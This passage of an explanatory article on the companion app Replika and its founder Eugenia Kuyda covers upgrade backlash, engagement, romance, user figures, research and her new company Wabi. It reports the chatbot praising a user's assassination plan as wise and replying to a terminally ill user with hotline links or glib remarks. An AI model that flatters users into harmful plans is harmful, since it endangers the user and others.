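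The psychiatrists disagreed about whether Chail had been psychotic, but one on each side thought the encouragement might have influenced him. Dr Brown, who treated him, considered him particularly vulnerable to it. Professor Blackwood, instructed by the prosecution, thought the app's supportive programming may have reinforced his intentions. Hilliard concluded that Chail had become psychotic by Christmas but had formed the idea before his illness, and sentenced him to nine years, starting in a secure hospital.

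The case shows what indiscriminate support looks like, but it is poor evidence that Replika can turn a user into an assassin. Both times, Replika offered Chail comfort in response to what he had just typed, first with a reply that helped save his life and six days later with one that called his plan wise. A friend who had understood the first conversation would not have praised the plan.

### Users who refused the upgrade

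Many Replika users did not welcome better models, because they wanted more than good answers. Kuyda explained this reaction in late 2024 on *Replika is building your next friend*, an episode of the podcast Pioneers of AI. She said that if she woke up to find her husband five times smarter, she would ask for her regular husband back. Users could tolerate gradual change, but when Luka replaced a model overnight, they felt that they had lost a partner. Kuyda spoke by phone to hundreds of them after the changes of 2023, and the company introduced a version history that let people return to the model they had started with.

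She took up the subject again in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model that some users had grown attached to, with GPT-5. Altman soon promised to bring the old model back, as Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* reported. In another machine-made summary, TBPN Digest's *Replika's Eugenia Kuyda on the GPT-4o deprecation backlash* (2025), Kuyda says that Replika had been through this many times. The biggest jumps between models caused the biggest revolts, even when the new model was plainly smarter. Luka was still running a small transformer it had built in 2020, for users who refused to move. (The summary bears the date 7 August but discusses GPT-4o's return, so she probably spoke a few days later.)

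The podcast transcript supports the main point, since a version history is useful only if the old models keep running. Neither interview says how many people stayed on the old models. Users also revolted over changes unrelated to intelligence. Kuyda told The Cognitive Revolution that when Luka once removed the option to choose a Replika's profile picture, the outcry was "insane" and brought a large number of one-star reviews.

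These reactions make upvote share harder to use as a guide. An A/B test can show that users on average prefer model B's replies, but someone who has talked to model A for a year is judging whether this is still the same companion. According to the August summary, Kuyda had concluded that a company cannot run such tests on people who have formed attachments.

### The models since 2023

In February 2023 Kuyda announced much larger models for Replika. Free users would move to a model with 6 billion parameters and then to one with 20 billion, and subscribers would get one with 175 billion. Luka was fine-tuning models that others had trained, and planned to replace them with its own models of similar size.

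By 2025 she favoured models whose makers publish the weights, above all Meta's Llama. According to TBPN Digest, she considered closed models such as GPT and Claude largely unusable for Replika because their makers had trained them so heavily on human ratings that they no longer sounded like people talking. Luka had also had trouble with ratings, though its ratings came from people in the middle of a conversation. She had also said on Pioneers of AI that Luka uses users' feedback but does not train on their conversations, and that it is always testing several models.

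Replika's App Store listing for 2026 advertises the "biggest update since 2017", with better memory, calls, internet access and image generation. Luka has not made public which models are behind it. As of September 2026, Replika's help page describes the system only as a combination of the company's own large language models, other companies' models and scripted dialogue. The scripts have been in use longer than any model Luka has named, although Kuyda estimated in 2023 that generative models already supplied 90% of the product.

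## What Kuyda said Replika was for, and its growth to millions of users

Kuyda thought that knowing why someone would want the conversation mattered more than having the best model. On The Cognitive Revolution in February 2023, she recalled that people loved Replika even though its first generative models worked so poorly that they might as well have picked words at random. "Most companies use conversational AI as a means to an end," she said, whereas Replika's purpose was the conversation itself.

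### Talk without a task

Kuyda estimated that 99% of conversations have no particular goal, and said that even engineers devoted to efficiency "can't shut up". She argued that developers of dialogue models check whether replies are correct, specific and relevant, but that after a good evening with a friend, people say they felt heard or a little less lonely. She found ChatGPT, then about three months old, an astonishing tool for finding and writing things, and used it to polish her English emails. But she did not consider it conversational, because nobody talked to it about anything.

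That last judgement now looks wrong, because the protests over GPT-4o in 2025 showed that an assistant built for tasks could become a companion without its makers planning it.

Kuyda came to want a companion that did more than talk. In 2023 she imagined a future Replika sifting through its user's emails. In late 2024, on Pioneers of AI, she described the early app as a "fantasy AI" with no connection to the user's real life. She now wanted Replika to know where its user worked, read their messages and perhaps join their video calls.

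### Always there and never judging

In September 2020 Kuyda told the Lex Fridman Podcast that the most precious thing people could give each other was "deep empathetic understanding", along with "unconditional positive regard", the psychologist Carl Rogers's term for accepting a person without conditions. She argued that people who feel accepted begin to accept themselves, and that they change only after that. By 2023 she was describing Replika more simply, as a companion that is available 24 hours a day, does not judge and is always on the user's side. Some men told her they liked Replika because they had to be strong everywhere else. She also mentioned widowers, carers, people with disabilities and gay people who could not come out where they lived.

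Early users' experiences support part of this. Katt Roepke, a 19-year-old café worker interviewed for Futurism's *Your New Best Friend* in early 2018, talked to her Replika for almost two hours a day. She told it things she kept from her parents, siblings and boyfriend, who all lived in the same house. When she ranted about a co-worker, it suggested she pray for the co-worker. Roepke did, and stopped being angry. Software can easily refrain from judging, but Replika could not give Brooke Lim, who had a terminal illness, the understanding that Kuyda had put first. It asked where she saw herself in five years, and when she answered honestly, it replied with links to a suicide hotline or something glib.

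Astrid Weiss, who studies human-robot interaction in Vienna, told Futurism of a different objection. Chatbots "don't give back the same way as humans give back", so people may come to expect too much of them and too little effort from themselves. Kuyda's answer, in 2023, was that the AI must also talk about its own feelings, or users will feel they are talking to a wall. This makes the exchange feel mutual, but it isn't, given her own admission in 2018 that Replika understood nothing.

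By late 2024, Kuyda had qualified the idea of a friend who is always on the user's side. She said a good companion should sometimes challenge people and even advise them to drop a friend who was pushing them down. The program would have to give that advice after hearing only the user's account of the friendship.

### From feeling better to flourishing

Kuyda said in 2020 that a company promising to reduce loneliness had to measure it. Luka asked users right after a conversation whether they felt better, worse or the same, and users said they felt better after 80% of conversations. To measure longer-term effects, she suggested questionnaires such as the UCLA loneliness scale, on which people report how often they have recently felt lonely or connected to others. She admitted that such answers are imprecise but thought a large enough group would still show a trend.

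Like the share of liked replies, the 80% figure measures only a momentary reaction. It also has no comparison group, and some of those users might have felt better after an hour of television or just with the passage of time.

In 2023 Kuyda wanted to train models to increase happiness. Luka was working on letting users choose before a conversation whether it should challenge, inspire or comfort them, and rate afterward whether it had. She thought aiming for happiness would also stop Replika from displacing human company, since happiness depends so heavily on real friendships.

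By late 2024 Kuyda had decided that happiness was too narrow a goal. A person whose friend has just died is unhappy but may still be living well. She took the word "flourishing" from a long-running Harvard study and used it to cover meaning, close relationships, mental and physical health, and financial stability. A companion with this goal would notice that its user hadn't spoken to a friend for months and suggest writing to them, or suggest a walk after the user had spent five hours on Twitter.

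The company has kept the idea. In *AI isn't the problem, it just forgot real life*, Dmytro Klochko (2026) calls flourishing the "single goal" of Replika's largest update. Neither Klochko's statement nor Kuyda's 2024 interview gives a flourishing score, which would be much harder to produce than the 80% figure because flourishing changes over months or years, and a new job, an illness or a marriage can easily affect it more than an app does.

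### Attention, payment and children

Kuyda's strongest warning, also from late 2024, was about companies that build companions to hold people's attention. She compared the technology to nuclear power, which can be very good or very dangerous. If a companion's purpose is engagement, selling things, or influencing votes, she could only see it going "in a pretty bad direction". A relationship that occupies someone all day is usually unhealthy. She therefore wanted the user to pay "and not be the product". She hoped people would eventually pay by donation, according to how much the companion had helped.

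In February 2023, Kuyda said that people who used Replika on a given day sent it an average of 100 messages, more than most people send to all their real friends. "I don't like that metric," she said, and added that Luka had never tried to raise it. After 50 messages, the app made Replika seem tired and stopped awarding experience points, though the user could keep chatting. This only mildly discouraged long sessions, and the points gave people a reason to come back later. Her denial is also hard to reconcile with Luka's deliberate "love-bombing" of early users.

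Subscriptions remove the advertiser's reason for keeping people on the app, but they still reward the company for keeping customers. If Replika helps a lonely subscriber make friends and the subscriber then cancels, the company loses income because it met its goal. Donations from people it had already helped would fit Kuyda's aim better. Charging users also doesn't rule out making money from their data. According to the Mozilla Foundation's review of Replika, the company reserved the right to share personal information other than chats for targeted advertising, and possibly to sell it, unless users opted out.

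Kuyda's position changed the most on children. In early 2018 teenagers could use Replika with parental supervision, and Replika's slide deck lists 13- to 19-year-olds as 20% of users. By February 2023 the app was for adults only. Kuyda said then that it had "always" been age-gated, which is true if a minimum age of 13 counts. That month Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children and the lack of effective age checks. In late 2024 Kuyda argued for keeping minors away from AI companions "at least for now", because nobody knew how the apps affected them and because young people at school have easier ways to meet others. She did not expect regulation to work, since the technology changed too fast, and hoped public awareness would help instead.

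### Romance

Kuyda estimated in February 2023 that perhaps 40% of users wanted a romantic partner, and about a week later she put it at "half or 30%". She said the interest in romance had surprised the company, partly because its leaders were women. In late 2024 she repeated that she had never imagined people falling in love with Replika.

The films Kuyda cites make her surprise hard to believe fully. In New York Magazine's *The Man of Your Dreams*, she said, "We wanted to build Her," referring to the film about a man who falls in love with his AI assistant. When asked on The Cognitive Revolution what Replika might become by 2030, she named Joi, the holographic girlfriend in the second *Blade Runner* film. She may well not have expected it in 2017, but by her own account the company knew by around 2018, when it first tried to stop sexual conversations.

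Kuyda maintained that Luka had never promoted Replika as a sexual product, but users pointed to its advertising. The Mozilla Foundation noted that critics found the marketing "cringe at best, and predatory at worst" for its focus on lonely men, and that the paid version had unlocked sexting until early 2023. The app's presentation was still suggestive in 2024, when Rana el Kaliouby, the host of Pioneers of AI, created a friend and named her after the girl detective Nancy Drew. The friend was a blonde in a red bathing suit who soon sent a voice note about how intimate it all felt. Kuyda blamed the cartoonish avatars, which the company was about to replace.

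In February 2023 Luka limited erotic roleplay and aimed to keep conversations at what Kuyda called a PG-13 level. She said the company had tolerated it since about 2018 because users with disabilities, or who had lost a partner, told "heartbreaking stories" about what it meant to them. But generative models now wrote most replies, and she saw no way to make unfiltered ones completely safe. She also feared that the most vocal users would push Replika towards becoming an adult product. No one had pressured the company, she said, and it accepted a small loss of revenue. Users were outraged, and many said that the companion they loved was no longer the same. Kuyda called them a small minority, but people who wanted only romance also felt the change. In March Luka restored the earlier behaviour for those who had joined before 1 February but kept the limits for everyone else.

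The episode is the best evidence that Kuyda would give up money for her idea of the product. She called the adult market "free money" and thought it could bring in tens of millions of dollars a month. The company still kept romance in the product, however, and had reason to. Built In's *Love in the Age of AI* reports that around 60% of users, apparently meaning paying subscribers, consider themselves in a romantic relationship with their Replika.

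### How many people used it

Most published totals count everyone who ever signed up.

| Date | Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 November 2017 | 1.5 million | People on the waiting list | Futurism |
| Undated, 2017 or 2018 | 1.4 million | "Total sign ups" | Replika |
| Early 2018 | Over 500,000 | People signed up to chat | Futurism |
| 2018 | 2.5 million | Users, not further defined | Press figure |
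| 2021 | Over 10 million | Registered users | Fedorenko |
| Late 2024 | Over 30 million | People who had signed up | Pioneers of AI |
| May 2026 | Over 40 million | People who had come to the app since 2017 | Klochko |

The waiting list probably explains why the early figures conflict. If the slides date from autumn 2017, their 1.4 million "sign ups" would be people who had asked for an account, many of whom didn't have one yet. The 1.5 million people on the list and the 500,000 accounts add up to two million, the number who, according to Klochko, "showed up in two months". The press figure of 2.5 million could be the same sum a little later. Such a sum would count twice anyone who moved from the list to the app.

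The pandemic clearly helped. Replika added half a million users in April 2020, its fastest growth until then, according to Every's *Artificial Intimacy*. But the total rose from over 10 million in 2021 to over 30 million in late 2024, an average of roughly half a million a month, about the same as in April 2020, and has grown at a similar rate since. Isolation in 2020 can't account for that sustained growth. Better models and excitement about AI after ChatGPT are likelier reasons.

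Far fewer people use Replika than have signed up for it. In July 2023 the company reported 2 million active users and 500,000 paying subscribers, according to Jeremy Kahn's (2023) *Stigma of dating a chatbot will fade, Replika CEO predicts*. Fortune (2024) gave the same two numbers eleven months later. Two million is about one-fifteenth of the 30 million sign-ups Replika had by late 2024. In 2021 Replika handled over 10 million messages a day. If users averaged 100 messages a day then, as they did in 2023, only about 100,000 people wrote to it on a typical day.

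Subscriptions explain the company's survival better than sign-ups do, since anyone could join for free. Kuyda said in 2023 that Luka had raised $11 million in its early years and had since been profitable and self-funded, with a team of about 100. A quarter of active users paid, which is a high share, and they weren't typical app buyers. Nathan Labenz, who interviewed her, recalled her saying that half of the paying users were on Android, where he would have expected 10 or 20% of an app's revenue. But Built In still lists 500,000 subscribers alongside a total of 40 million users. If the subscriber figure is current and not just the old one repeated, millions of new sign-ups have added hardly any paying customers.

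### What researchers found

Klochko writes that researchers at Stanford, Harvard and elsewhere found "again and again" that Replika deepens human connection rather than replacing it, but the available studies support a weaker claim.

Bethanie Maples and colleagues at Stanford surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika and published the results in 2024. The blog of the headset maker Vive reports that 63% had experienced at least one positive outcome, such as friendship. A year before publication, Kuyda described the survey as one "we" had finished with Stanford. She said that about 30 participants (3% of the sample) had turned to Replika when they felt suicidal and that it had helped them through. Even a fraction of those cases would matter a great deal if the app really made the difference.

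A survey like this can't establish that it did. The students were already users, so the sample was less likely to include people who had tried Replika and left, perhaps because it made them feel worse. There was no similar group without the app, and the participants themselves judged what had helped. Their accounts still deserve attention, because a person who says a conversation stopped them from attempting suicide knows something about it that an average can't show, but the accounts can't be used to estimate how often Replika has the opposite effect.

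Anna Kuletskaya (2026), in *Близость по запросу* ("Intimacy on demand") for the Russian newspaper Kommersant, summarised a newer study of attachment, published in the journal Psychology & Marketing. The researchers analysed more than 1,000 Reddit discussions of Replika and surveyed 600 Americans who talk to its companions. Users who found the bot more caring and responsive rated their well-being higher. They were also more anxious about not controlling the relationship, since the developer might change a warm companion into a curt one overnight.

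This is also a correlation. A responsive bot may improve people's lives, but contented people may also be more likely to see a bot as caring. The anxiety is easier to explain, because Replika's users had already experienced such changes in 2023. The anxiety also complicates Kuyda's philosophy, because the warmth that was supposed to make people feel secure gives them more to lose when the company changes the product.

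Kuyda's evidence that Replika helps human relationships came largely from users' letters and reviews. One man discovered that his wife was "cheating" on him with a Replika. The couple talked about what she had been missing, their marriage improved, and he wrote to thank the company. To find out how common such outcomes are, researchers would have to offer Replika to some lonely people at random, withhold it from others, and compare the two groups' friendships and loneliness months later.

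### Kuyda's next company

Klochko is now Replika's chief executive. Kuyda has a newer company, Wabi, which began as a platform for making and sharing small apps. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz led Wabi's $20 million first funding round in 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Replika Founder Opens Wabi's AI Assistant for Group Chats* (2026).

On 19 October 2026 Wabi opened a shared AI assistant to the public. Friends or relatives start a group chat for an activity, and the assistant can help them plan a trip or build them a calendar or tracker in the chat. Users can connect their email, calendars and bank accounts so that it can carry out tasks. In the exercise that led Kuyda to Replika, she and her team had given conversations about making arrangements the lowest score. With Wabi she is trying to have an assistant handle the arrangements while people keep talking to one another.

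On 29 October Wabi (2026) announced that it had raised $55 million, five times the $11 million that Luka had raised by 2023, at a valuation of $1.25 billion. The assistant was free at launch, and Kuyda had not yet decided how to charge for it.
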